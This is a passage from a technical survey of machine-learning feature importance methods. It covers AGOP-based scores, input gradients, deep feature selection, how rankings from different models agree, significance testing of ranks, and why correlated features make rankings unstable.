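but its value doesn't depend on which valid set you choose. It also has a direct meaning: if only feature d moves one unit away from a centre, the squared distance is P_dd. For the identity matrix, the diagonal always gives a three-way tie.

When one eigenvalue dominates, the two rules give the same order, because squaring positive numbers doesn't reorder them. With several large eigenvalues they can disagree even without ties. Take

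P = [[1.2, 0, 0], [0, 1, 0.9], [0, 0.9, 1]].

The diagonal gives X₁ a score of 1.2 and X₂ and X₃ scores of 1 each, so X₁ ranks first. The eigenvector formula also gives X₁ 1.2 but gives X₂ and X₃ 1.41 each, so X₁ ranks last. The eigenvector score favours features whose effect is spread over several directions, which the model's predictions don't justify.

### From the distance measure to the model's slopes

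Both scores describe the distance measure and leave out the weights and the positions of the centres. Bumps with opposite signs can partly cancel, for instance, and make the output much flatter than P suggests. The gradient of the network, the list of its slopes in each feature, includes these effects:

∇f(x) = −P · Σ_m w_m · exp(−½·d²(x, c_m)) · (x − c_m).

If the examples hardly differ from the centres in some feature, that component of x − c_m is nearly zero. When P is diagonal, the slope in that feature is then also nearly zero, even if the feature's entry in P is large.

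The average gradient outer product (AGOP) summarises the slopes of a trained model over n examples:

AGOP = (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)·∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ.

Like P, it has a row and a column for each feature. Its d-th diagonal entry is the average squared slope in feature d. An off-diagonal entry is positive if the slopes in its two features tend to have the same sign and negative if they tend to have opposite signs. Engineers use the eigenvectors of this matrix in the active subspace method to find the few directions in which a function varies most.

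Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, used the AGOP to train a model as well as to describe one. Their recursive feature machine is a kernel model with a centre at every training example and a learned matrix M in place of P. M starts as the identity matrix, so all features count equally, and the machine finds the weights by solving a system of linear equations. It then computes the model's AGOP, uses it as the new M, and solves for the weights again. Features along which the model has steep slopes therefore count more in the next round's distances. After a few rounds, the diagonal entries of M give a ranking of the features.

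This procedure resembles what happens in an ordinary neural network, whose first layer multiplies the features by a weight matrix W. Each diagonal entry of WᵀW is the sum of the squared weights on one feature. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed that training makes WᵀW roughly proportional to the AGOP. They trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 tabular datasets, and the median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. They proved exact proportionality only in special cases, such as training on a single example with first-layer weights that start at zero. Where the relation holds, squared first-layer weights and squared slopes should give similar rankings.

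In one of their experiments, they trained a network on 40,000 photographs of faces to detect lipstick, and it classified 90.79 percent of the test photographs correctly. The diagonal's values were largest around the eyes. Accuracy fell by 3.66 percentage points when they replaced everyone's lips with those of one person, and by 27.22 points when they replaced the eyes. The diagonal had therefore correctly shown that the network relied more on the eyes, although a person would look at the mouth.

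The loop can also exaggerate such shortcuts, because each round stretches the features that the last model used most. In another test, Radhakrishnan and colleagues added a small star, whose colour indicated the class, to pictures of trucks and planes. A neural network came to rely on the star alone, and so did recursive feature machines.

### xRFM, the version for tables

In *xRFM* (2025), Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues adapted the method to large tables. xRFM first trains a small model on a sample of the data and finds the top eigenvector of its AGOP, the direction in which the output varies most. It splits the data at the median along that direction and repeats the process until each part, called a leaf, has at most 60,000 examples. Each leaf gets its own recursive feature machine. During tuning, xRFM also tries a version that keeps only the diagonal of the AGOP, weighting each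 column separately. xRFM had the lowest average error on 100 regression datasets in a benchmark that included boosted ensembles and neural networks, so its feature rankings come from a competitive predictor.

xRFM can rank features differently in each leaf. In an artificial example from Beaglehole and colleagues, the target depends on x₁, x₃ and x₅ when x₀ is positive, and on x₉, x₁₁ and x₁₃ otherwise. A single recursive feature machine would mark all seven features as relevant, whereas xRFM splits on x₀ and then finds the right three features on each side. To rank features over the whole dataset, an analyst still has to combine the leaves. A plain average of their matrices could mislead because the published algorithm divides each matrix by its largest entry, so a leaf where the output barely changes would count as much as one where it changes a lot.

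Beaglehole and colleagues measure feature importance using either the diagonal of the average gradient outer product (AGOP) or its top eigenvector, whose signs show which features push the prediction in opposite directions. The two methods can rank different features first. For a breast cancer dataset, the researchers name the mean number of concave points on the cell nuclei as the most important feature, but the standard error of the nuclei's compactness has the highest importance in the top eigenvector. They leave as an open question how well the AGOP works as an explanation compared with Shapley values and tree-based scores.

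*Interpretable QSPR Modeling using Recursive Feature Machines and Multi-scale Fingerprints* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) offers a third reading, from a chemistry study of which parts of a molecule affect its solubility. The paper standardises each molecule's features x, computes xᵀMx, and averages over the molecules. One way to divide xᵀMx among the features is to give feature d the amount x_d·(Mx)_d. If the features have mean 0 and variance 1 and are uncorrelated, the average amount for feature d is the diagonal entry M_dd. If the features are correlated, the average also includes off-diagonal entries, so the ranking can change even when M does not.

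### Averaged input gradients

The AGOP squares the slopes before averaging them, but a simpler score averages them directly. Hechtlinger (2016), in *Interpretation of Prediction Models Using the Input Gradient*, proposed computing the model's slope with respect to each feature at every test example and taking the mean. For a linear model, this returns the coefficients. For a neural network, the software that computes gradients for training can also compute these slopes, so the score needs no extra models.

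Hechtlinger tested this score on 25,000 film reviews, with one feature for each word in the dictionary. The words with the largest positive averages included "excellent" and "great", and those with the largest negative averages included "worst" and "waste". A linear rule built from the averages agreed with the network on 99.6 percent of the reviews, so the network was close to linear, which is the easiest case for this score.

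The averaged gradient fails when a feature raises the output for some examples and lowers it for others. In the two-coin puzzle, where the target is whether the coins show different faces, the exact rule for coins coded 0 and 1 is f = X₁ + X₂ − 2X₁X₂. The slope in X₁ is 1 − 2X₂, which is 1 when the second coin shows 0 and −1 when it shows 1. With fair coins, this slope averages to zero, and so does the slope in X₂. Both features therefore score zero, although together they determine the target. Averaging the squared slope instead gives each feature a score of 1.

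A third option is to average the absolute slopes. The table compares the three averages for features with different patterns of slopes over ten examples.

| Feature | Slopes | Average | Average absolute value | Average square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1 in all ten | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rare but steep | 5 in one, 0 in nine | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Changing sign | 3 in five, −3 in five | 0 | 3 | 9 |

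The steady feature ranks first by average slope, second by average absolute slope and last by average squared slope. Squaring gives a few steep slopes a lot of weight, so it suits a search for features that occasionally matter a great deal. Absolute values are closer to what people usually mean by average importance. The plain average is reliable only when the slopes rarely change sign.

A classifier's feature ranking can also depend on whether the analyst differentiates its scores or its probabilities. Most networks compute an unbounded score and then convert it to a probability p between 0 and 1. The slope of the probability is p(1 − p) times the slope of the score. That factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. If the score slopes are equal, an example at p = 0.5 therefore counts about 25 times as much as one at p = 0.99 in an average of probability slopes, and over 600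 times as much in the AGOP.

Slopes are also a poor basis for comparing networks with forests. A decision tree gives the same output everywhere between two thresholds, so its slope is zero at almost every example. An analyst applying the AGOP to a forest would have to measure changes over larger steps, and the step size would affect the ranking. Permutation and SHAP importance don't need slopes and can be computed with the same procedure for both families.

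### Deep feature selection

Deep feature selection learns importance scores as weights inside the network. Li, Chen and Wasserman (2015) developed it in *Deep Feature Selection* to identify stretches of DNA that switch genes on and off, and Li, Shi and Wasserman (2018) used it in a search across the whole human genome in *Genome-wide prediction of cis-regulatory regions using supervised deep learning methods*. The method adds a layer in front of an ordinary network that multiplies each feature x_d by its own weight w_d. During training, a penalty on the sizes of these weights pushes them towards zero, and a feature whose weight reaches zero drops out. The sizes of the remaining weights give the ranking.

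The weights in deep feature selection don't always reach zero, so an analyst has to choose a cut-off below which a weight counts as zero. The usual penalty is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and it pushes every weight towards zero with the same force, however small the weight is. If each training step moves a weight by 0.01 towards zero, a weight of 0.004 jumps to −0.006 and then back to 0.004. *Feature selection using stochastic gates* reports that ordinary gradient descent with this penalty performs poorly in practice and doesn't make the input layer sparse, so its method uses random gates to control the features instead.

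A more basic problem is that later layers can undo the weights. Suppose the network multiplies feature A by 1 in the added layer and by 1 again in the next, and multiplies feature B by 0.1 and then by 10. Both features reach the rest of the network at full strength and have the same effect on the output, but A's score is ten times B's. Penalising the later weights as well limits how much they can do this, but the ranking then depends on the balance between the two penalties. In *Feature Importance Ranking for Deep Learning*, Wojtas and Chen (2020) raise the related objection that using shrunken weights as importance scores is theoretically justified only for linear models.

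The name "DFS" also covers more than one algorithm. D'Agostino and colleagues cite the original method in their comparison, but they link to code for a later algorithm called deep feature selection, developed by other researchers with a different training procedure. Their "DFS" results apply to that code and may not apply to the original 2015 method.

### A selector and an operator

Wojtas and Chen's method searches for the best group of s features, where the user chooses s. A mask, which is a list of zeros and ones with exactly s ones, marks the features in a group. Choosing 5 of 10 features allows 252 masks, so a computer could check them one by one. But Wojtas and Chen also chose 85 of 784 pixels in images of 3s and 8s, which allows more than 10¹⁰⁰ masks, too many to check this way.

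They therefore train two networks together. The operator predicts the target from the features that a mask leaves visible. The selector receives only the mask and predicts the operator's average loss, so it learns which groups of features lead to good predictions. Training begins with random masks, until the operator's performance differs reliably from one mask to another. The networks then alternate, with the selector training on the operator's latest losses and helping to propose new masks, and the operator training on those masks. Each new batch also contains random masks, slightly altered versions of the mask the selector currently rates best, and the mask that worked best in the previous round. This variety makes the search less likely to settle too early on a mediocre group of features.

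To propose a mask, the algorithm starts with every entry at ½ and calculates how much raising each entry would lower the selector's predicted loss. It keeps the s features with the largest predicted reductions, then tries swapping weak ones for promising features it left out. After training, the same calculation at the final mask gives the importance scores.

Wojtas and Chen give the operator the mask as a second set of inputs so that it can distinguish a hidden feature from one whose value is zero, such as a black pixel. The operator for the 784-pixel images therefore has 1,568 inputs. Unlike permutation importance, the method scores a model that has been trained to make predictions with features missing.

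But the scores still depend on how the selector behaves on masks outside its training data. It trains only on masks of zeros and ones, because a feature is either included or left out. The search, however, starts at ½, and the final scores are slopes, which measure how the selector's output changes when a mask entry changes by a small fraction. The training data don't directly determine those slopes.

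The choice of s also matters, because if more than s features are relevant, some have to be left out of the group. If two features are copies of each other, a small group needs only one, and the search may keep either. D'Agostino and colleagues set s to half the number of features, so for their 64-pixel digits the method had to pick 32 pixels whether or not the classes differed in that many. They tuned the method with a single random seed because of its time and memory demands, and on some datasets its training did not appear to converge.

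### What happens when a feature changes units

Changing a feature's units shouldn't affect what it can reveal about the target, but it changes several of these scores. For example, doubling a feature's values can change its score even if the model is adjusted so that every prediction stays the same.

| Score | After doubling the feature's values |
|---|---|
| Impurity, gain, permutation and SHAP importance | Unchanged |
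| Diagonal of P or of the AGOP | Divided by 4 |
| Eigenvector score of the kernel network | Changes by no fixed factor, and other features' scores change too |
| Averaged input gradient | Divided by 2 |
| Deep feature selection weight, with later layers fixed | Divided by 2 |
| Selector's slope at the final mask | Unchanged |

The eigenvector score behaves worst. For P = [[2, 1], [1, 2]], both features score 2.83. Doubling the values of X₁ changes the matrix to [[0.5, 0.5], [0.5, 2]]. The score of X₁ then falls to 0.96, and that of X₂ falls to 2.16 although its values have not changed. The diagonal entry for X₁ falls from 2 to 0.5, while the entry for X₂ stays at 2.

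In practice, the analyst would retrain the model, which can also change its predictions. A height difference of 10 centimetres is 0.1 in metres. To respond equally strongly to height in either unit, the kernel network needs a diagonal entry 10,000 times larger when height is in metres, and the penalty on U for that entry is also 10,000 times larger. The retrained network may therefore rely less on height just because it is measured in metres.

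The usual remedy is to standardise each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, as Beaglehole and colleagues do for xRFM. A slope then measures the effect of a typical change in the feature, and the scores are easier to compare with those of a forest. If the target is a sum of linear effects of independent features, a model that has learned the exact rule on standardised features has an AGOP diagonal entry of (coefficient)² × (variance) for each feature, using the coefficient and variance from before standardising. Scornet found the same quantity for impurity importance in trees of limited depth. Without standardising, the AGOP diagonal and impurity importance can disagree. A feature with coefficient 5 and standard deviation 0.1 has a squared slope of 25, against 1 for a feature with coefficient 1 and standard deviation 1, but it contributes only a quarter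 as much variance to the target.

Standardising is less suitable for images. If a pixel is black in 356 of the 357 digits and bright in the remaining one, its standard deviation is tiny, so standardising puts that one image nearly 19 standard deviations from the pixel's mean. A kernel network that starts with equal weights would then compute a large distance between that image and all the others because of a single stray mark. Leaving the pixels unstandardised avoids this problem. Because they already share one brightness scale, a slope then measures the effect of the same change in brightness at every position.

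## How much rankings from different models agree on real data

Two models rarely rank a dataset's features identically, so researchers measure how close two rankings are in several ways. Suppose one model ranks five features in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and another swaps the first two and the last two, giving 2, 1, 3, 5, 4.

Spearman's rank correlation uses d, the difference between a feature's positions in the two rankings of p features:

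ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (p·(p² − 1)).

Four features have moved by one place, so Σd² = 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Kendall's rank correlation looks at pairs of features:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs.

Eight of the ten pairs keep their order and two reverse it, so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Both measures equal 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, and average zero for unrelated ones. But they give different numbers for the same disagreement, so a Spearman value from one study isn't directly comparable to a Kendall value from another.

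Many users look only at the top of a ranking. Top-k overlap is the share of the first k features that two rankings have in common. Jaccard similarity divides the number of shared features by the number of distinct features across both lists.

| k | First k features in each ranking | Top-k overlap | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1} and {2} | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | {1, 2} and {2, 1} | 1 | 1 |
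| 3 | {1, 2, 3} and {2, 1, 3} | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | {1, 2, 3, 4} and {2, 1, 3, 5} | 0.75 | 0.6 |

The jump from no overlap at k = 1 to full overlap at k = 2 is a good reason to report more than one k. When two lists partly overlap, Jaccard similarity is lower than the fraction of features they share. If the lists share m features, it equals m/(2k − m), so three shared features out of five give 3/7, or 0.43, rather than 0.6. Two random rankings of p features also share k/p of their first k by chance, on average, which is 75 percent for the top three of four features but 11 percent for the top five of 47.

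### Putting different models on one scale

Raw importance scores from different model families are in different units. Gain is a reduction in training loss, permutation importance is a loss of accuracy, and the diagonal of the AGOP contains squared slopes. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), 24 of 25 data scientists said that values from different explanation methods are not directly comparable.

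Dividing each model's scores by their sum removes the units, but the scores can still grow with effect size at different rates. Two features with effects of 3 and 1 get 75 and 25 percent of the total if the score uses absolute sizes, and 90 and 10 percent if it uses squares. Converting scores to ranks removes this difference too, but then a swap between two features with almost no importance counts as much as a swap between two features with large, clearly different scores.

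Using SHAP for every model makes the scores more comparable, because each score is then an average change in the prediction and the same rules divide the credit. However, SHAP needs predictions from incomplete sets of features. These usually come from filling the gaps with values from a sample of other examples, called the background data, and averaging the results. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* that changing the background distribution changes the quantity being calculated, so two SHAP rankings of one model can differ even if both calculations are exact. As with slopes, the ranking can also depend on whether a classifier's probabilities or its unbounded scores are used. A fair comparison between families keeps these choices the same for all models.

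### Agreement on the first feature and below it

Electrospinning uses a high voltage to draw a polymer solution into very thin fibres. In *Cross-Model Consistency of Feature Importance in Electrospinning*, Mahdian, Ender and Pardy (2026) trained 21 models on 96 experiments to predict average fibre diameter from four machine settings, then ranked the settings by SHAP importance in each model. The models included linear models, tree ensembles, kernel models, neural networks and nearest-neighbour models, which predict from the most similar examples.

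| Setting | Mean rank | Standard deviation of rank |
|---|---|---|
| Solution concentration | 1 | 0 |
| Flow rate | 2.9 | 0.92 |
| Applied voltage | 3.0 | 0.93 |
| Distance from tip to collector | 3.1 | 0.53 |

All 21 models put solution concentration first, but they agreed on the order of the other three settings no better than chance. The average Spearman correlation between models was 0.584, and agreement on the top three was 0.778. If every model put concentration first and ordered the other three settings at random, the expected Spearman correlation would be 0.6. Each top three would leave out one of those three settings. Two models would leave out the same one a third of the time, for an overlap of 1, and different ones otherwise, for an overlap of 2/3. The expected overlap is therefore 1/3 + (2/3 × 2/3) = 0.778, which matches the study's figure.

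The models may not have ordered the lower places at random, though. A setting that fell randomly into places two to four would have a standard deviation of 0.82. Distance varied less than that, while flow rate and voltage varied more, so distance tended to stay in third place while the other two moved between second and fourth. Depending on the model, an engineer could conclude that flow rate was the second most important setting or the least important. Some of the disagreement may come from weak models, because the averages include all 21 models. The best tree ensembles explained nearly 90 percent of the variance in diameter, while the neural networks did worse and gave less stable results.

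With more features, comparing whole rankings can suggest that models agree while comparing only the top features suggests they don't, or the reverse. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, trained models to predict whether 5,964 shipments of health supplies went by air rather than by truck or ship. Of the 47 features, four were numerical, such as weight and unit price, 38 marked the destination country, and five marked the type of product. The models were logistic regression (a linear model for classification), three neural networks, a random forest and gradient boosting, with test accuracies between 83.3 and 86.8 percent.

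Balfaqih and Arief averaged each model's SHAP scores over 20 training runs before comparing the models. Over all 47 features, the Spearman correlations between models ranged from 0.83 to 0.98. But the average Jaccard similarity of their top five features was only 0.44, which means that two models typically shared about three of the five. Some pairs shared only one, and others shared all five. The correlations over all features were high because most features had very low scores in every model.

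The disagreement cut across model families. Logistic regression and the two smaller neural networks relied heavily on destination and product type, while the largest network and the tree ensembles favoured quantity, price, weight and value. The second group was also more accurate. Balfaqih and Arief's encoding may have affected the top fives as well. They spread the destination over 38 columns, so destination could matter a great deal in total without any one country reaching the top five.

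They also checked whether the models relied on the features ranked highest. Replacing a model's five top-ranked features with their training averages changed its predicted probabilities by 18.3 percentage points on average, compared with 4.7 points for five random features. A yes-or-no feature can't take an average value, so they repeated the test with values drawn from real shipments, and the gap remained. The models did, then, use different features. The test can't confirm the exact order within each top five, because it only compares the top five with random choices.

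*Comparing Explanations between Random Forests and Artificial Neural Networks* (Harris and Grzes, 2019) shows the reverse pattern in rankings of 66 features for individual patients in a glaucoma dataset. Random forests and a neural network hardly agreed on the full ranking but agreed much more on the top five features. With 170 patients, most of the features added little, and the models ordered them almost randomly. Many unimportant features can therefore raise or lower the correlation between full rankings, depending on whether the models order those features consistently.

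### Agreement within and between families

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026), a larger study, compared rankings for single predictions. It trained four tree ensembles and logistic regression on 24 datasets and kept only the test examples that all five models put in the same class. Across 93,510 comparisons of SHAP rankings, the average Spearman correlation was 0.676 between two tree ensembles and 0.415 between a tree ensemble and logistic regression. Among the tree ensembles, pairs of boosted models averaged 0.71 to 0.73, while pairs of a boosted model and a random forest averaged 0.59 to 0.61.

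In a further test with neural networks, the average correlations were:

| | Linear | Tree-based | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.827 | 0.525 | 0.509 |
| Tree-based | | 0.717 | 0.509 |
| Neural | | | 0.552 |

Rankings from two neural networks agreed only slightly more than rankings from a neural network and a tree ensemble did. Belonging to the same family therefore predicts agreement well for linear models and trees, but not for neural networks.

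In census data on income, the most important features were marital status, relationship and occupation for XGBoost, and education, sex and age for logistic regression. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would see a warning only in the logistic regression ranking, even for people whom both models put in the same income class. But models that agree on the class can still give different probabilities, such as 0.55 and 0.99, so their rankings may be explaining different predictions.

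### Separating the model, the scoring method and the seed

Two rankings can differ because the models learned different rules, because the scores measure different things, or because of random choices during training or scoring. An experiment can separate these causes only if it changes one at a time.

Krishna and colleagues kept each model fixed and applied six explanation methods to its individual predictions. One model was a neural network that used seven features to predict risk scores for criminal defendants. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants. Plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an input. Gradient times input agreed closely with integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference input. The first two methods agreed poorly with the other two,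 probably because the first two measure the effect of a small change in a feature, while the others estimate how much the feature's actual value contributed.

The same difference made SHAP and LIME disagree about one shipment in the freight data. SHAP gave the quantity a positive contribution in most models, while LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one example, gave it a negative slope. Both can be right, because the shipment's quantity may favour air more than a typical shipment's does, even though a slightly larger quantity would favour air less.

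Different importance methods can rank a model's features similarly. In *The impact of feature importance methods on the interpretation of defect classifiers*, Rajbahadur, Wang and colleagues used 18 datasets to predict which parts of a program contain bugs. They ranked the features of five kinds of model by permutation importance, SHAP and each model's built-in score. For the same model, the permutation and SHAP rankings nearly always had a Kendall correlation above 0.6. The built-in rankings also agreed strongly with the other two for random forests and XGBoost, but only moderately for neural networks and weakly for logistic regression and single decision trees.

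Agreement fell sharply when Rajbahadur and colleagues compared the built-in scores of different models, which changes both the model and the method. They measured agreement among the rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1 and averages about 0.2 for five unrelated rankings. W ranged from 0.13 to 0.70, with five datasets below 0.2 and only two above 0.4. The five models did not all agree on the top feature in any dataset, although this is a strict test, because one model with a different top feature is enough to fail it.

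Rajbahadur and colleagues attribute the disagreement to interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. They generated data from the weighted sum 20x₁ + 10x₂ + 5x₃ + 2.5x₄ + 0.5x₅, and every method found the same top three features. When they added the products x₁x₃, x₂x₃ and x₁x₂, the top threes from the models' built-in importance measures no longer had any feature in common, while SHAP and permutation importance still agreed. This result is surprising because the products account for less than 1 percent of the variance of the sum, and it needs replication. In the real data, agreement improved after they removed features with a selection algorithm, but rankings of fewer features also overlap more by chance.

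Mixing up these causes can mislead researchers. Rajbahadur and colleagues describe one study that used logistic regression coefficients and found a strong link between measures borrowed from social network analysis and defects in a file. A later study used a different importance score and found a negligible link. The two papers don't show whether the data or the scores caused the conflict. Rajbahadur and colleagues also surveyed 29 software studies and found that only four gave a reason for their choice of method.

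How much random seeds change a ranking depends on the model and on whether you compare the full ranking or only the top five features. In the freight study, each new seed changed the training data as well as the model's random choices. Logistic regression had the most stable full ranking, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.917 between runs, against 0.76 to 0.79 for the tree ensembles. For the top five, the Jaccard similarity between runs was 0.80 for gradient boosting and 0.76 for the random forest, but only 0.38 for a small neural network. Seeds can't explain much of the 0.44 between models, because Balfaqih and Arief averaged over 20 seeds before comparing them.

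Thackshanaramana B reports that retraining XGBoost with new seeds on the same data didn't change its rankings. This is probably because XGBoost by default uses every row and column for each tree, so the seed has almost no effect. The result is weak evidence about forests or neural networks. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no complete ranking can both reflect the model and stay the same after retraining. It also reports unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets.

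SHAP itself can add randomness. Hwang and colleagues varied the training seed and the seed for SHAP's background sample separately. The training seed usually mattered more on two datasets with fewer than 1,000 records, while the background seed did on two with about 45,000. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) also found that, in neural networks that model students, the training seed mattered far more than the explanation seed.

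Hwang and colleagues found the most instability when they used 100 background rows to explain a neural network's predictions about borrowers. Between pairs of runs on the same trained network, a borrower's top feature differed 42.9 percent of the time. Some of this disagreement may come from SHAP's random choice of feature sets, which their seeds didn't fully control. Averaging over many borrowers would remove some of the noise from a global ranking.

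### Combining rankings

When models disagree, an analyst can merge their rankings into a consensus. Mehradfar, Sepehri and colleagues (2026) did this in *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning*, using 476 recipes for the fatty particles that carry RNA medicines into the body. They trained logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost on 808 features to predict whether a particle would deliver mainly to the liver. Each feature's consensus rank was the median of its three SHAP ranks, with ties broken by its average share of total importance.

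The median of three ranks doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest are. A feature ranked 300th by logistic regression, 2nd by the forest and 4th by XGBoost gets a consensus rank of 4, and it would get the same rank if logistic regression had ranked it 10th. With two tree ensembles and one linear model, the tree ensembles can determine the consensus rank whenever they agree, regardless of the linear model's rank.

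The results fit this concern. Mehradfar and colleagues retrained all three models on the top 20 consensus features and measured AUC, the probability that a model scores a random example of one class above a random example of the other. On the test set, the forest's AUC stayed at 0.866, XGBoost's fell from 0.874 to 0.851, and logistic regression's fell from 0.839 to 0.724. The 20 features therefore preserved the tree models' performance much better than the linear model's. The test figures may be slightly optimistic because the ranking used SHAP values from the same test examples. In cross-validation on the training data, the forest's AUC did fall, from 0.882 to 0.854.

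An analyst can instead combine the models before scoring the features. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) found that this gave more stable rankings than averaging the models' separate scores. An analyst can also report only the comparisons on which all models agree. For electrospinning, this would put concentration above the other three settings and leave those three unordered, which is less informative than a full ranking but doesn't hide the disagreement.

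### Testing whether a rank is more than noise

A global score is usually an average over a limited number of examples, so it has a standard error. Significance tests check whether random sampling could have produced the order of the scores. In *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2024) test the top feature against each of the others and accept its first place only if it passes every comparison. They then test the second feature against those below it, and continue down the ranking until a test fails. The calculation accounts for the top feature having been chosen because it had the highest score.

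Suppose three features score 0.15, 0.12 and 0.11, with independent errors and a standard error of 0.01 each. The difference between two scores then has a standard error of about 0.014. The gap between first and second place is 2.1 times that, which gives a p-value of about 0.03. The gap between second and third is 0.7 times the standard error, which gives a p-value of about 0.48. At the usual 5 percent level, the analyst can report which feature is first but not which is second.

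An older approach computes confidence intervals for all the ranks at once. It must correct for every pair of features (1,081 pairs for 47 features), so it often fails to confirm real differences. Goldwasser and Hooker avoid most of this problem by testing the ranks in order from the top. They also offer a version that keeps drawing samples until the top K features are settled. Repeating an ordinary test until it gives a significant result would produce too many false positives, so this version uses tests that stay valid when repeated as samples accumulate.

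These tests account only for sampling noise in the scores of one fixed model. With enough samples, even a tiny difference in scores becomes significant. Two freight models could each have a top five that passes these tests and still share only three of those features. More samples would make each ranking more precise but wouldn't make the two rankings more alike.

### Why agreement doesn't establish correctness

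Flaws in a dataset affect every model trained on it. Balfaqih and Arief removed freight cost and pack price before training because both nearly revealed the mode of transport. If they had kept freight cost, all six models might well have ranked it near the top. That agreement would have accurately described the models, but it would have been of little use to someone choosing how to send a shipment, because freight cost depends on that choice.

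Stable rankings can also be inaccurate. Hwang and colleagues replaced SHAP's random background rows with a few averages from k-means clustering, and the rankings became much more stable from run to run. But on the borrower data, the top three features often differed from those in a reference calculation that used the full training data. For a decision tree, 89 percent of the comparisons with the reference exceeded the threshold for a large difference, compared with 6 percent for random rows. The freight study also used k-means backgrounds, which may explain part of its stability.

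Developers can train a model so that different explanation methods agree more about it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) does this by adding a training objective that rewards similar results from two explanation methods, but acknowledges that this doesn't in itself make the model more interpretable.

Research on human experts gives some reason to value consensus anyway. *Models of Consensus for Multiple Agent Systems* (2013) cites a 1976 study in which the consensus judgement was correct more often than 42 of 43 individuals. But combining judgements works best when people make different mistakes, and models trained on the same dataset tend to make the same ones. The paper also cites Einhorn's 1974 argument that consensus is necessary for correct judgement but not sufficient. Consensus isn't always necessary for correct feature rankings, though. If two models rely on different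 copies of the same temperature column, their rankings conflict, but each ranking is correct about its own model.

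## Why correlated features give different rankings

Many models can predict a dataset about equally well while relying on different features. Breiman (2001) called this the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give contradictory accounts of one incident. In one of his examples, reproduced in lecture slides from Bowdoin College, a researcher wants the best five of 30 variables for a linear model. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five, and many of them may fit almost as well as the best. Rudin (2025) points out in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that a good fit then isn't enough to identify which model generated the data.

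*Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) defines a Rashomon set as all the models of one class whose loss is within a chosen margin of the lowest. If the lowest loss is 0.200 and the margin is 5 percent, the set contains every model with a loss of up to 0.210. Rankings can differ a lot within such a set. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compared the ranking from the single best tree with the ranking from the best 10,000 or so. The Kendall correlation was 0.71 on a diabetes dataset but −0.22 on a banking one. Using the best 100 trees raised these figures to 0.89 and 0.64.

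Correlation makes it easy to replace one feature with another. Suppose Y = X₁ + noise, and X₁ and X₂ both have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation r. The best model predicts X₁. A model that uses only X₂ can predict r·X₂, and its mean squared error is higher by 1 − r². With r = 0.5 the increase is 0.75, but with r = 0.98 it is only 0.04, which might be hard to detect with a small test set.

### Faithful, stable and complete

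In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Drake Caraker, Bryan Arnold and David Rhoads proved that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when equally good models rank two features in opposite orders. A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts A above B whenever A has the higher score in that model. It is stable if it is the same for every model, and complete if it orders every pair of features.

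The proof takes a few lines. Let f and g be two equally good models, with A scoring higher than B in f and B scoring higher than A in g. A complete ranking must put one of the two first, say A. If the ranking is stable, A also comes first when the ranking describes g. But B scores higher in g, so the ranking isn't faithful to g. If the ranking puts B first instead, it isn't faithful to f. ∎

The argument works for any model family and any scoring method, and the researchers also checked it with the proof assistant Lean. It doesn't depend on how accurate f and g are or how correlated A and B are. Those properties still matter because nobody would worry about a ranking from a bad model, and correlation makes opposite orders likely.

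How often the order reverses depends on how similar the two features' scores are. If A and B play exactly the same role in the data, each should come first in half of the retrained models, so any fixed order contradicts half of them. Otherwise, let Δ be the average difference between their scores and σ the standard deviation of that difference across models. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the share of models that reverse the usual order is Φ(−Δ/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. When Δ/σ is 0.5, for example, 31 percent of models reverse the order. Across 1,325 correlated pairs from six datasets, this formula matched the measured rates well when Δ/σ was above 0.5. For lower ratios, it predicted a reversal rate of 40 percent on average, but the measured rate was 18 percent.

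High correlation alone does not make the ranking of two features unstable. In a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, the largest perimeter and largest area of the cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their order reversed at a rate of 48 percent across 50 XGBoost models. Mean area and the mean number of concave points have a correlation of 0.82, but one is clearly more important, and their order reversed at a rate of 2 percent. In a dataset of 32,581 loans, three pairs of features had correlations between 0.50 and 0.86, and none had an unstable order.

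### How each family divides the credit

For boosting, *The Attribution Impossibility* also predicts how unequal the scores become. Take two equally useful features with correlation r. The first tree splits on one of them, perhaps because of a tiny numerical difference. What that feature can't account for in the other is a share 1 − r² of the other's variance. The researchers assume that the two features then win later splits in the proportion 1 to 1 − r². Out of T splits, the first feature gets T/(2 − r²) and the other gets (1 − r²)·T/(2 − r²). If importance is proportional to the number of splits, then

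score of the feature picked first / score of the other = 1/(1 − r²).

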